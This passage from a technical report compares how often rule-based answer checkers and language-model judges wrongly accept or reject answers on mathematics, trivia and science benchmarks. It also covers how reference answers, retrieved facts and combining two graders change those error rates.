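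The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer. The SymPy checker's average acceptance rate of 16% depends only on the share of large numbers in the test, where 206 of the 1,287 references were 10,000 or above. The same flaw would never appear on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, but it could appear often on a benchmark of counting problems with large answers. Comparing whole numbers exactly would remove the flaw, whereas reducing the tolerance to one part in a billion would only raise the threshold to a billion.

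Some checkers also accept 100 times the reference answer, or a hundredth of it, in case the model has written a percentage. If the reference is 0.5, they accept 50%, as intended, but also 50 without the percent sign.

### Error rates on models' own answers

Xin's audit does not show how often models write the forms that the checkers reject. For example, a checker that fails on every trailing full stop makes no such errors if the models never write one. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in a smaller check, which ran a parser on 201 reference answers and 47 rewritten forms but did not estimate errors on model outputs. In the study's main experiment, the parser could read 789 of 792 model outputs. That suggests parsing failures can be rare when the parser suits the task, but a readable answer can still receive the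 wrong verdict.

To measure errors on real responses, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training sets, collected responses from several models, and had GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the reference. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (κ = 0.93) on a sample of 1,000 responses, which also included general science. GPT-4o was given the extracted answer, so the results probably leave out some correct answers lost at extraction.

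The table shows S for three checkers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model from early 2025. Huang and colleagues report recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, so S is 1 − recall.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
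| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The VERL checker mostly compares strings, while the other two convert LaTeX into mathematical expressions, which roughly halves the strict errors on three of the four mathematical sets. Math-Verify rejected 5% to 12% of correct mathematical answers here, but in its LaTeX configuration it rejected 20% of Xin's rewrites. Xin describes the audit's rates as a lower bound on the rates for real outputs. This comparison casts doubt on that, although the versions and settings may differ. Gupta and Joshi cite an S of 10.4% for another rule-based checker on 500 MATH problems, with no lenient errors.

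Lenient errors were also rare in Huang and colleagues' results. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 0.99 in mathematics and 0.98 in general science. But precision also rises with the share of responses that are correct, so it does not equal 1 − L. If 80% of the science answers had been correct, Math-Verify's precision of 0.98 would have implied an L of about 4%.

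In tests by Huang and colleagues, the rule-based checker Math-Verify rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Its recall averaged 0.92 on the two reasoning models and was higher on the weaker ones. They attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers are more complex and harder for the rules to parse correctly. An error rate measured on one model may therefore underestimate the rate for its successors. This matters in training because the model improves while the checker stays the same.

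The general-science questions, which include physics and finance, were the hardest for all three checkers. Recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58, and two of the three rejected more than half of the correct answers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to more varied and less structured answers. Units are one difficulty. "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same duration, but a checker without a rule for converting them treats them as different answers.

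## How often language-model judges err in each direction

An LLM judge can recognise wordings that no programmer anticipated, so it should reject fewer correct answers than a rule-based checker. But it can also overlook a difference that a string comparison would catch. Researchers have measured lenient error rates (L) from 0 to 40% and strict error rates (S) from 0 to 39% for language-model graders, and they disagree about which error is more common. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the reference answers, the labels and the kinds of wrong answer the graders had to detect.

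### Eight graders on the same answers

Feng and colleagues compared eight existing graders on 400 EVOUNA answers that their annotators had checked against the facts. Of these, 272 were correct, 112 were incorrect, and 16 gave no real answer or could not be determined to be either. The answers came from systems available in 2023, but the judge was a much newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The judge was run with three prompts, each containing the question, the list of reference answers and the answer to be graded. One prompt asked for a yes-or-no verdict, one for a mark on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and one for any number in that range. The table also includes BEM, the equivalence model that Bulian and colleagues trained on human ratings, and PEDANTS, a small classifier that Li and colleagues based on their quiz rules. For graders that give partial marks, L and S are averages, as defined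 earlier.

| Grader | L | S | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% | 41.6% |
| Token F1 | 6.9% | 66.6% | 36.8% |
| Answer contains a reference | 5.8% | 28.4% | 17.1% |
| BEM | 39.5% | 15.3% | 27.4% |
| PEDANTS | 31.8% | 16.4% | 24.1% |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 7.1% | 16.1% | 11.6% |
| LLM judge, any mark from 0 to 1 | 6.2% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| LLM judge, yes or no | 2.7% | 19.8% | 11.2% |

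The three word-matching graders are strict. Exact match has an L close to zero because it accepts an incorrect answer only when the reference is also wrong, such as one that gives Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio. BEM and PEDANTS are mainly lenient. This may be partly because Feng and colleagues compared each answer with every reference and kept the highest score, which gave incorrect answers several chances to score well.

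The LLM judges had the lowest balanced errors, but their strict error rate (S) was two to seven times their lenient error rate (L). Most of this strictness came from the references. For the yes-or-no judge, separate rates for the answers that EVOUNA marks correct and incorrect can be calculated from the judge's overall L and S, its balanced error on each group and the groups' weighted sizes. The judge rejected roughly 62% to 69% of the correct answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect, but only about 6% or 7% of the correct answers that EVOUNA marks correct. The wrongly marked answers were less than a quarter of all correct answers but produced more than 70% of the judge's strict errors.

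Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern while developing their grader. Yes-or-no judging of 624 answers against the references produced 66 strict errors and 5 lenient ones. The strict errors occurred mostly where the references were incomplete.

Half of the sample's answers are ones that EVOUNA marks incorrect, which makes the judge look stricter than it would be on EVOUNA as a whole. With the full dataset's proportions, the calculated rates give an S of about 11% or 12% and an L of about 6%. The estimate of L is rough because few of the answers that EVOUNA marks correct were factually wrong.

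The judges' balanced errors were higher on Natural Questions (14.8% to 15.9%) than on TriviaQA (6.5% to 6.8%). Wang and colleagues found that word matching also rejects far fewer correct answers on TriviaQA, so TriviaQA's reference lists probably cover more of the acceptable answers.

Feng and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model, but reported only its balanced error. On the 285 labelled answers that Terra graded under every prompt, which were the easier cases, its balanced error as a reference-based judge was 5.0% to 5.1%, compared with 5.6% to 5.9% for DeepSeek. The prompts told judges to withhold a verdict if the evidence was inconclusive. Terra did so for 8% to 13% of all the answers, and DeepSeek for about 0.5%.

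In an audit of four earlier DeepSeek graders, 79% to 89% of the labelled answers that received "cannot judge" were correct. If a scoring program treated that verdict as a rejection, most of those rejections would therefore be strict errors.

### Underspecified answers on TriviaQA

In 2024, Thakur and colleagues described LLM judges as tending towards leniency, but they also found that the judges that agreed best with people made more strict errors than lenient ones.

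In one study, nine models answered the same 400 TriviaQA questions, and eleven language models judged each answer "correct" or "incorrect". One person also labelled each answer. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B were the best judges. Newer models have since replaced all eleven judges, so the study is now more useful for the kinds of error it identified than for its ranking.

GPT-4 Turbo accepted 66% of underspecified answers, such as "Edward" for "Edward VI", but only 2% of answers that named a wrong person or thing, so its overall L depends on the mix of wrong answers. If 10% of incorrect answers were underspecified and the rest named the wrong thing, L would be about 8%. If 40% were underspecified, L would be about 28%, even though the judge would treat each kind of answer the same way as before.

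The finding about strict errors compares counts, not rates. When most answers are correct, a judge has more opportunities to make strict errors than lenient ones, so a larger number of strict errors doesn't show that the strict error rate, S, is higher than the lenient error rate, L. Incomplete references cannot explain all of the strict errors, since many of the judges sometimes rejected a response that repeated a reference answer word for word.

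### Questions with one correct answer

If incomplete references cause most strict errors, judges should do better on questions with only one correct answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues created such a test in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), using two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions). They removed the options and kept only the questions specific enough to answer without them. People then graded the models' free-form responses. Recent judges that had the reference answer, including small ones, agreed with the human grades about as closely as two people agreed with each other.

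Chandak and colleagues measure agreement by Scott's π, a variant of Cohen's kappa. It calculates chance agreement, p_e, from the average of the two graders' acceptance rates. A high value limits both kinds of error. The share of answers on which the two graders differ is

(1 − π)(1 − p_e)

and with yes-or-no verdicts, Scott's p_e is never below 0.5. The graders therefore differ on at most (1 − π)/2 of the answers.

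On competition problems from MATH, Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, reached a π of 0.97 when it had the reference answers, so it differed from the labels on at most 1.5% of the answers. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached 0.98 with the reference answers but only 0.72 without them.

The MATH labels came from Math-Verify instead of people. If Math-Verify wrongly rejected an answer and a judge accepted it, the comparison would count that as a lenient error by the judge. The high agreement means there can be few such cases on MATH, but they may be much more common in a larger study that also used rule-based labels.

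*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 families. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B was also one of the judges. A program labelled each solution by extracting its final answer and comparing it with the key. The judges saw the question, the reference and the whole solution.

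Microsoft's Phi-4 was the best judge, matching the labels on 89.55% of 64,824 solutions, followed by Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. For these three judges, about 60% to 65% of the errors were lenient.

Phi-4's lenient errors made up 6.3% to 6.8% of all its verdicts, and its strict errors 3.7% to 4.2%. The gap between L and S is wider than the gap between these shares whenever correct solutions outnumber incorrect ones. If 80% of the solutions were correct, L would be between 31% and 34% and S about 5%. If half were correct, L would be about 13% and S about 8%.

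Many of these lenient errors may be labeling errors. The program marked a solution incorrect whenever it could not extract an answer, so a judge that found the answer and rightly accepted it appeared lenient. The results on multiple-choice questions support this explanation. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the three best judges agreed with the labels on 87.8% to 88.0% of solutions when they gave one-word verdicts. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, they agreed on 79.4% to 79.5%.

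Wrong labels may explain the low HellaSwag scores better than the common sense that the task requires, which is Laddha and colleagues' explanation. The judges were given the correct answer and only had to compare it with the one in the solution. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, every competent judge would disagree with that same fifth and score just under 80%, as they did. The study is therefore weak evidence that good judges tend to be lenient.

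Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, compared an LLM judge with a rule-based checker on mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the judge had an L of 33.6% and an S of 16.2%. The rule-based checker was better in both directions, with no lenient errors and an S of 10.4%. Its J was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for the judge.

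Gupta and Joshi's comparison does not name the judge model or the source of the labels. The judge's error rates correspond to a Scott's π of at most about 0.5, whatever the share of correct answers. DeepSeek-V3 did better on MATH, even without reference answers. The high error rates therefore probably reflect that judge or its prompt rather than the difficulty of recognising equivalent answers in mathematics.

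### What determines the direction

The table brings together five measurements that separate L from S, including the two human-checked examples from the start of the report.

| Grader | Task | L | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Chae and colleagues) | Fire-safety law | 3.2% | 15.0% |
| Exact match, then an LLM judge (*VisualNeedle*) | Details in crowded images | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, yes or no (Feng and colleagues) | Short factual questions | 2.7% | 19.8% |
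| LLM judge in Cai and colleagues | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (Gupta and Joshi) | Calibration sets with artificial wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

Gupta and Joshi find that model-based graders generally lean towards accepting answers. They cite AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that scores answers instead of writing a verdict, as an exception. The DeepSeek and GPT-4o judges are exceptions too.

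Some of the apparent conflict comes from how researchers count errors. The MATH-500 judge's lenient error rate (L) is twice its strict error rate (S), but if 80% of the answers were correct, it would make about 13 strict errors and 7 lenient ones in every 100 verdicts. Lenient errors would outnumber strict ones only if fewer than about 67% of the answers were correct. Thakur and colleagues' best judges could likewise have made more strict errors than lenient ones while having a higher L than S.

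The type of task alone does not determine whether a judge errs by being lenient or strict. In mathematics, the judge in Cai and colleagues' study accepted a third of the wrong answers, while Qwen3-1.7B made almost no errors of either kind. On short factual questions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made mainly strict errors, but GPT-4 Turbo accepted most underspecified answers.

Incomplete references explain strict errors better, if the labels follow the facts. In Feng and colleagues' sample, the yes-or-no judge had an S of 19.8%, close to the 22.5% a grader would get by copying EVOUNA's labels. A judge can therefore look this strict just by following its references.

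The same explanation fits the fire-safety judge, which treated short official replies as complete and penalised extra detail. The judge for the image questions made almost no strict errors. Those questions ask about small visible details, so the references probably omit fewer correct answers.

The rate at which a judge accepts wrong answers (L) depends on how closely those answers resemble correct ones. GPT-4 Turbo easily recognised a wrong name but accepted a vague one. AceMath-7B-RM's low L was measured on wrong answers that researchers created artificially, which may be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes.

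Plausible reasoning can also mislead a judge that sees the whole solution. When Laddha and colleagues let Qwen2.5-3B reason at length instead of giving a one-word verdict, its grading accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school math problems, fell from 96.0% to 85.5%. The errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the reasoning and missed that the final answer didn't match the correct one, a mistake it could not have made if it had seen only the extracted answer.

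More reasoning is not always harmful, however. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

Changing the judge's prompt can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Feng and colleagues tested two prompts with the same model, references and answers. The yes-or-no prompt told the judge to give no credit for a partially correct answer, while the five-point prompt allowed partial marks. Switching from the yes-or-no prompt to the five-point prompt raised L from 2.7% to 7.1% and reduced S from 19.8% to 16.1%.

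Some small judges are far more sensitive to instructions. When Laddha and colleagues told judges to be lenient, give partial credit and forgive minor errors, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% because it began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. When Phi-4-mini reasoned at length, an instruction to be strict reduced its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% because the model began to reject correct answers. The same two instructions changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points when it gave one-word verdicts.

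Larger judges are usually more accurate, but size does not explain whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. In Thakur and colleagues' study, judges that agreed less with people tended to make more errors of both kinds. Laddha and colleagues' smallest judges were the least accurate, although the small model Qwen3-1.7B did well when Chandak and colleagues used it to compare answers on MATH.

Training has a clearer effect on whether a grader is too lenient or too strict. BEM and PEDANTS, both trained or built specifically to recognise equivalent answers, were mainly lenient on EVOUNA. Gupta and Joshi report that other specialised graders are more accurate than general language models but tend to be too strict, missing valid variants of an answer. They conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a language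 model. The evidence here supports that conclusion and also shows that the same judge can lean either way on different sets of references and wrong answers.

### Correct answers in second-language English

Strict errors may also be more common for people writing in a second language. Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, tested whether graders penalise the English of second-language speakers. They wrote 40 correct and 20 incorrect answers to short questions on basic science and quantitative reasoning, then rewrote each answer with features such as missing articles, wrong tenses and unusual word order, without changing its scientific content.

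Three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B, judged both versions. Their instructions were to assess understanding and ignore grammar and fluency. Each model judged every answer under three wordings of the instructions, and the most frequent verdict counted. The models' developers have since released newer ones.

| Grader | S, standard English | S, second-language English | L, standard English | L, second-language English |
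|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 30% | 25% |

The 5% for Qwen2.5-7B is two correct answers rejected out of 40, and the difference from the other two models, which rejected none, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). The test was also too small to rule out strict errors by those two models. A judge with a true strict-error rate (S) of 7% would have about a 5% chance of accepting all 40 correct answers.

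Kamalov and colleagues found a more consistent change in the probability that each model assigned to the verdict "correct". For correct answers, this probability was lower for the second-language version on 95% of items with Qwen2.5-7B, 98% with Phi-4-mini and 62% with Mistral-7B. The average reduction was 0.055 for Qwen2.5-7B but about 0.001 for the others, too little to change a verdict unless the model was already close to undecided. Language can therefore affect a judge's confidence, but the evidence that it changes verdicts is weak.

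Judges of similar size can differ greatly in how often they make lenient errors. Mistral-7B accepted six of the 20 incorrect answers in standard English, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted none. Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B each accepted one fewer incorrect answer in the second-language version. This change is too small to establish a pattern, but its direction is consistent with the language making judges slightly less likely to accept any answer.

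Kamalov and colleagues also simulated a tutoring program that chooses easier material after the grader marks a student's answer wrong. They assumed that the grader rejected 5% of one group's correct answers and none of the other's. Both groups started at the same level and learned at the same average rate, but after 100 steps the affected group had gained about 9% less ability. The simulation shows how the effect of a small difference in S could accumulate in such a program, but the 5% difference was an assumption based on the two rejected answers.

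## Reducing errors with reference answers, retrieved facts and additional graders

A judge that has a reference answer only needs to compare it with the response. Without one, the judge must work out the right answer itself, so its verdicts depend on how well it can solve the problem. It also tends to accept a wrong answer when it finds no obvious mistake. A reference answer reduces both problems, but an incomplete list of references also causes errors, as it did on EVOUNA. When references are incomplete, developers can give the judge facts from another source or add a second grader.

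### Judging without a reference answer

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and 14 open language models as judges on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions on academic subjects and logical reasoning. The same 15 models wrote the solutions. Each judge received the question and the full solution but no reference answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

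The judges often wrote their own solution and compared the response with it. These solutions were wrong more often on harder problems, so the judges rejected more correct responses. In the hard group, the judge's solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the strict errors. S therefore rose with difficulty, while L showed no consistent relationship to it.

L depended much more on which model had written the response. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Harder problems don't explain the difference, because Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once.

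Weak models' solutions often contradicted themselves or contained other visible errors. A stronger model might overlook one case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong result, leaving few errors for the judge to find. More capable judges were better overall, but their balanced accuracy on hard mathematics problems levelled off at about 0.65.

All 15 models are now old, so current judges may have quite different error rates. But the pattern held for nearly every judge in all three subjects, and it suggests that a judge's L, like Math-Verify's S, can rise when a stronger model writes the answers.

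Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same leniency in experiments covering three languages. Adding the reference answer changed up to 85% of a judge's verdicts, depending on the setting, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human labels. Ratings on a scale show a similar tendency. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges gave most responses marks near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most responses seeming strong in isolation.

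### What a correct reference adds

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge's own ability limits its grading. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts labelled each of the 1,200 responses three times. The researchers excluded from the analysis the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

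Five of the six models also served as judges. The experts had marked these models' answers, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had not. The table gives Cohen's κ between each judge and the experts when the judge had no reference, its own answer as the reference, or an expert's answer as the reference.

| Judge | Answered correctly: none | Own | Expert | Answered wrongly: none | Own | Expert |
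|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges were little better than chance on questions they could not answer. An expert's reference raised κ on those questions to between 0.56 and 0.81. With an expert's reference, Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest judge, agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without a reference. A judge's own answer worked poorly as a reference because, on these questions, it was wrong.

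The experts could see the expert-written references when they labelled the responses, which may have made their labels agree more with those of a judge given the same references. That cannot explain the whole benefit, because GPT-4o's references also helped when people had confirmed that they were correct. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average κ was 0.46 without references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's checked answers and 0.69 with the experts' answers. Checking a model's answers may therefore be enough for developers who lack the resources to write references from scratch.

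Using unchecked reference answers is risky because they may be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references that came with the existing benchmark. They also tested references that people had deliberately altered to be wrong. Average κ fell to 0.21, well below the result with no reference, mainly because judges rejected correct responses that disagreed with the altered reference.

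Krumdick and colleagues, however, saw cases in which a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and accepted the correct response anyway. Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with incorrect names and found that a judge's scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. Stronger judges may know more facts and so have more occasions to overrule the reference. This helps when the reference is wrong but makes it harder to measure agreement with it.

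### One correct answer and many acceptable ones

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) changed what a judge could see while keeping the model and the rest of its instructions the same. One experiment used 500 answer pairs from the HaluEval benchmark, each containing a correct answer and an invented answer to the same question. Another used 632 sentences from machine-written news summaries, which people had checked against the original articles. For the summaries, L is the share of faulty sentences that the judge left unmarked, and S is the share of sound sentences that it marked as faulty. Some values of L in the table are calculated from the published balanced accuracy and S.

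| Task | What the judge saw besides the question or summary | Balanced accuracy | L | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Nothing more | 0.645 | 17% | 54% |
| Questions | Background knowledge | 0.852 | 15% | 15% |
| Questions | Reference answer | 0.919 | 12% | 4% |
| News summaries | Nothing more | 0.565 | 7% | 80% |
| News summaries | Reference summary | 0.552 | 5% | 85% |
| News summaries | Original article | 0.769 | 16% | 31% |
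| News summaries | Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 7% | 70% |

On the questions, the reference answer helped more than a passage of background knowledge. Part of this advantage comes from the test's design, because correct answers tended to repeat the reference, which made a low S easy to achieve. The smaller reduction in L, from 15% to 12%, is a fairer measure of what the reference added.

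The judge with neither source was strict instead of lenient and rejected more than half of the correct answers. When Kumar and colleagues also removed the question, S fell to 20% and balanced accuracy rose by 0.145. They suggest that the question led the judge to think of its own answer and reject anything different. The instructions also changed slightly, so the experiment doesn't prove this, but it is consistent with the strict errors that Zhou and colleagues traced to judges' own wrong solutions. A reference-free judge can therefore be too strict when it has formed a wrong answer of its own, or too lenient when it fails to find the fault in someone else's.

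On the news summaries, adding a human-written reference summary reduced balanced accuracy from 0.769 with the article alone to 0.618. Two repeat runs gave 0.619 and 0.627. There are many good ways to summarise an article, so a sound sentence may have no counterpart in the reference. The judge marked such sentences as unsupported even though the article supported them. Chae and colleagues' fire-safety judge made a similar mistake with short official replies.

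The result comes from one judge and one set of news articles, but it gives developers a reason to tell a judge whether its reference is the only acceptable answer or one example. Otherwise, they may do better to give the judge the source material that any acceptable answer must come from.

A more capable judge did not make up for missing source documents. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Without the documents, the judges' balanced accuracies were between 0.565 and 0.587. With the documents, even the weakest judge reached 0.775.

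### Retrieving facts when references are incomplete

Feng and colleagues designed FactForm, the grader used for several results earlier in this report, for questions whose reference lists leave out correct answers. It accepts an answer that matches a reference and looks for other evidence only when there is no match. This order makes sense because, in their test, 55% of answers matched a reference and 98% of those were factually correct.

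FactForm first prepares a note on the question. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia search queries for the question. A program collects about 4,000 characters of text from the resulting pages, and a second call to the model condenses the text into a note of at most six short sentences. If the text does not settle the question, the model writes that in the note instead. The search does not use the answer being graded, so a wrong answer cannot steer it towards passages that seem to support that answer. FactForm uses the same note to grade every model's answer to the question.

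The judge then reads the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form with fixed choices. It records whether the answer commits to one candidate and how that candidate compares with the references. If the candidate doesn't match the references, the judge records whether the note supports or contradicts it. The judge uses its own knowledge only when the candidate differs from every reference and the note doesn't settle whether the candidate is correct. The last field records whether the answer contains a false statement about what the question asks.

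A program, not the judge, turns these choices into a mark. The table shows the marks for an answer that commits to one candidate.

| Comparison with the references | Note | Judge's own knowledge | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent, or more specific and consistent | Not needed | Not needed | 1 |
| No match | Supports the answer | Not needed | 1 |
| No match | Contradicts the answer | Not needed | 0 |
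| Less specific | Does not settle it | Not needed | 0.85 |
| Only some of the requested items | Does not settle it | Not needed | 0.6 |
| Different | Does not settle it | Correct | 0.75 |
| Different | Does not settle it | Unsure | 0.5 |
| Different | Does not settle it | Incorrect | 0 |

A false statement about what the question asks multiplies the mark by 0.25. The judge also estimates the probability, h, that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. If B is the mark from the form, the final score is

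s = 0.9B + 0.1h

For the question about the largest city in Ohio, the outdated reference is "Cleveland", but the note supports the answer "Columbus". B is therefore 1, and with h close to 1 the final score is also close to 1. The judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts from the references alone scored the same answer 0.

Feng and colleagues finalized the form and the marks before testing FactForm on the 400 labelled EVOUNA answers. L was 7.3% and S was 8.2%, for a balanced error of 7.7%. The yes-or-no judge, the best of the eight existing graders, had an L of 2.7% and an S of 19.8%. FactForm removed more than half of the judge's strict errors but made more lenient ones. At these rates, FactForm would make fewer total errors than the judge whenever more than about 28% of the answers were correct. Someone who considers lenient errors much more harmful might still prefer the judge.

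FactForm also ranked answers better than existing graders did. It gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher mark than a randomly chosen incorrect one 98.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 93.0% for the best existing grader.

Most of the improvement came from the form rather than the search. Without the note, FactForm's balanced error was 8.7%, which was 2.5 percentage points below that of the yes-or-no judge, because FactForm's judge could use its own knowledge to accept many correct answers missing from the references. With the note but without the form, the balanced error was 9.2%. The choice of marks mattered little. Feng and colleagues tried 729 alternative tables of marks, and the balanced error stayed between 7.3% and 8.1%.

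Giving the existing judges the note also improved them, in ways that depended on the prompt. The five-point judge mainly made fewer strict errors. The yes-or-no judge's L fell from 2.7% to about 0.6%, but its S fell only from 19.8% to 18.4%. A developer who most wants to avoid accepting wrong answers could therefore add the note to a strict judge without the form.

### FactForm's cost and failures

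FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer, compared with $0.0008 for a judge that used only the references. Both figures cover two runs per answer. Queries and notes made up more than a third of FactForm's cost, and a developer pays for them only once per question. If ten models answered the same questions, the cost per answer would fall to about $0.0022.

A plain yes-or-no judge does better than FactForm when the references are complete. On the answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the plain judge had a balanced error of 19.2%, compared with 24.4% for FactForm. Both figures are high because the few factually wrong answers in this group matched wrong references. The plain judge also did better on an earlier set of answers that Feng and colleagues used to develop FactForm, with a balanced error of 4.6% compared with 6.9%.

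FactForm's advantage may depend on the judge model as well. With GPT-6.1 Terra instead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FactForm's balanced error on the easier answers that all the graders marked was 7.1%. This was about two percentage points higher than for the three plain judges, though the differences were within the margin of error. Changing the model also affected FactForm's marks more than the five-point judge's, with an average difference of 0.033 compared with 0.021. Nearly all of FactForm's difference came from 4.4% of the answers, on which the two models filled in the form differently.

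Some errors come from the note. One question asked which number on the Beaufort wind scale equates to a gale, and the reference answer was 8. A system answered 9, and FactForm scored it 0.98 because the note loosely described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9. Other errors come from reading an answer too literally. FactForm scored "New Zealand Cricket" 0.02 when the reference answer was the New Zealand national cricket team, although the human labellers accepted the answer.

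Retrieval can also make a judge worse if it finds the wrong material. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a judge that looked for faults in answers made 12.4 false complaints per faultless answer without a source. The correct passages reduced this to 7.5, but passages from a different question raised it to 20.9. Wikipedia covers the subjects of EVOUNA's trivia questions well, so FactForm's results may not hold in specialised fields, where the search would find less.

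### The arithmetic of combining two graders

A developer can also add a second grader and accept an answer if either one accepts it, or only if both do. Suppose the graders have lenient error rates L₁ and L₂ and strict error rates S₁ and S₂. Let a be the share of incorrect answers that both graders accept, and b the share of correct answers that both reject.

| Rule | L of the combination | S of the combination |
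|---|---|---|
| Accept if either accepts | L₁ + L₂ − a | b |
| Accept only if both accept | a | S₁ + S₂ − b |

Under the first rule, a correct answer fails only if both graders reject it, so S cannot be higher than the lower of the two graders' S rates. An incorrect answer passes if either grader accepts it, so L cannot be lower than the higher of their L rates. Requiring both graders to accept has the opposite effects: S cannot be lower than the higher of their S rates, and L cannot be higher than the lower of their L rates.

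The size of the changes depends on a and b. If the graders err independently, a is L₁ × L₂ and b is S₁ × S₂. Suppose each grader has an L of 10% and an S of 20%, and marks the same 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect answers. Each rejects 200 correct answers and accepts 100 incorrect ones. Both reject only 40 of the correct answers (20% of 200) and accept only 10 of the incorrect ones (10% of 100).

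Now suppose the graders have the same error rates but tend to err on the same answers, perhaps because they use the same incomplete references. Both reject the same 160 correct answers and accept the same 60 incorrect ones. The table compares the two cases.

| Graders and rule | L | S | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader alone | 10% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Independent errors, accept if either accepts | 19% | 4% | 0.77 |
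| Independent errors, accept only if both accept | 1% | 36% | 0.63 |
| Shared errors, accept if either accepts | 14% | 16% | 0.70 |
| Shared errors, accept only if both accept | 6% | 24% | 0.70 |

If two graders make errors independently, accepting an answer when either one accepts it removes four-fifths of the strict errors. If they tend to make the same errors, it removes only a fifth, and the rise in lenient errors cancels that gain, so J is the same as for one grader.

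The formulas also show that neither rule is better in general. The J values of the two combinations add up to J₁ + J₂, whatever the overlap, so if one rule exceeds the two graders' average J, the other falls below it by the same amount. In the independent example, that amount is 0.07.

Adding a second grader can give worse results than using a good grader alone. In Cai and colleagues' study, the rule-based checker had a J of 0.90 on MATH-500, and the LLM judge had higher rates of both lenient and strict errors. If the judge rechecked every answer that the checker rejected, the combination would accept at least the 33.6% of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Its J could not exceed 0.66, even if the judge accepted every correct answer that the checker had rejected. If both graders had to accept an answer, S would be at least the judge's 16.2%, and J could not exceed 0.84.

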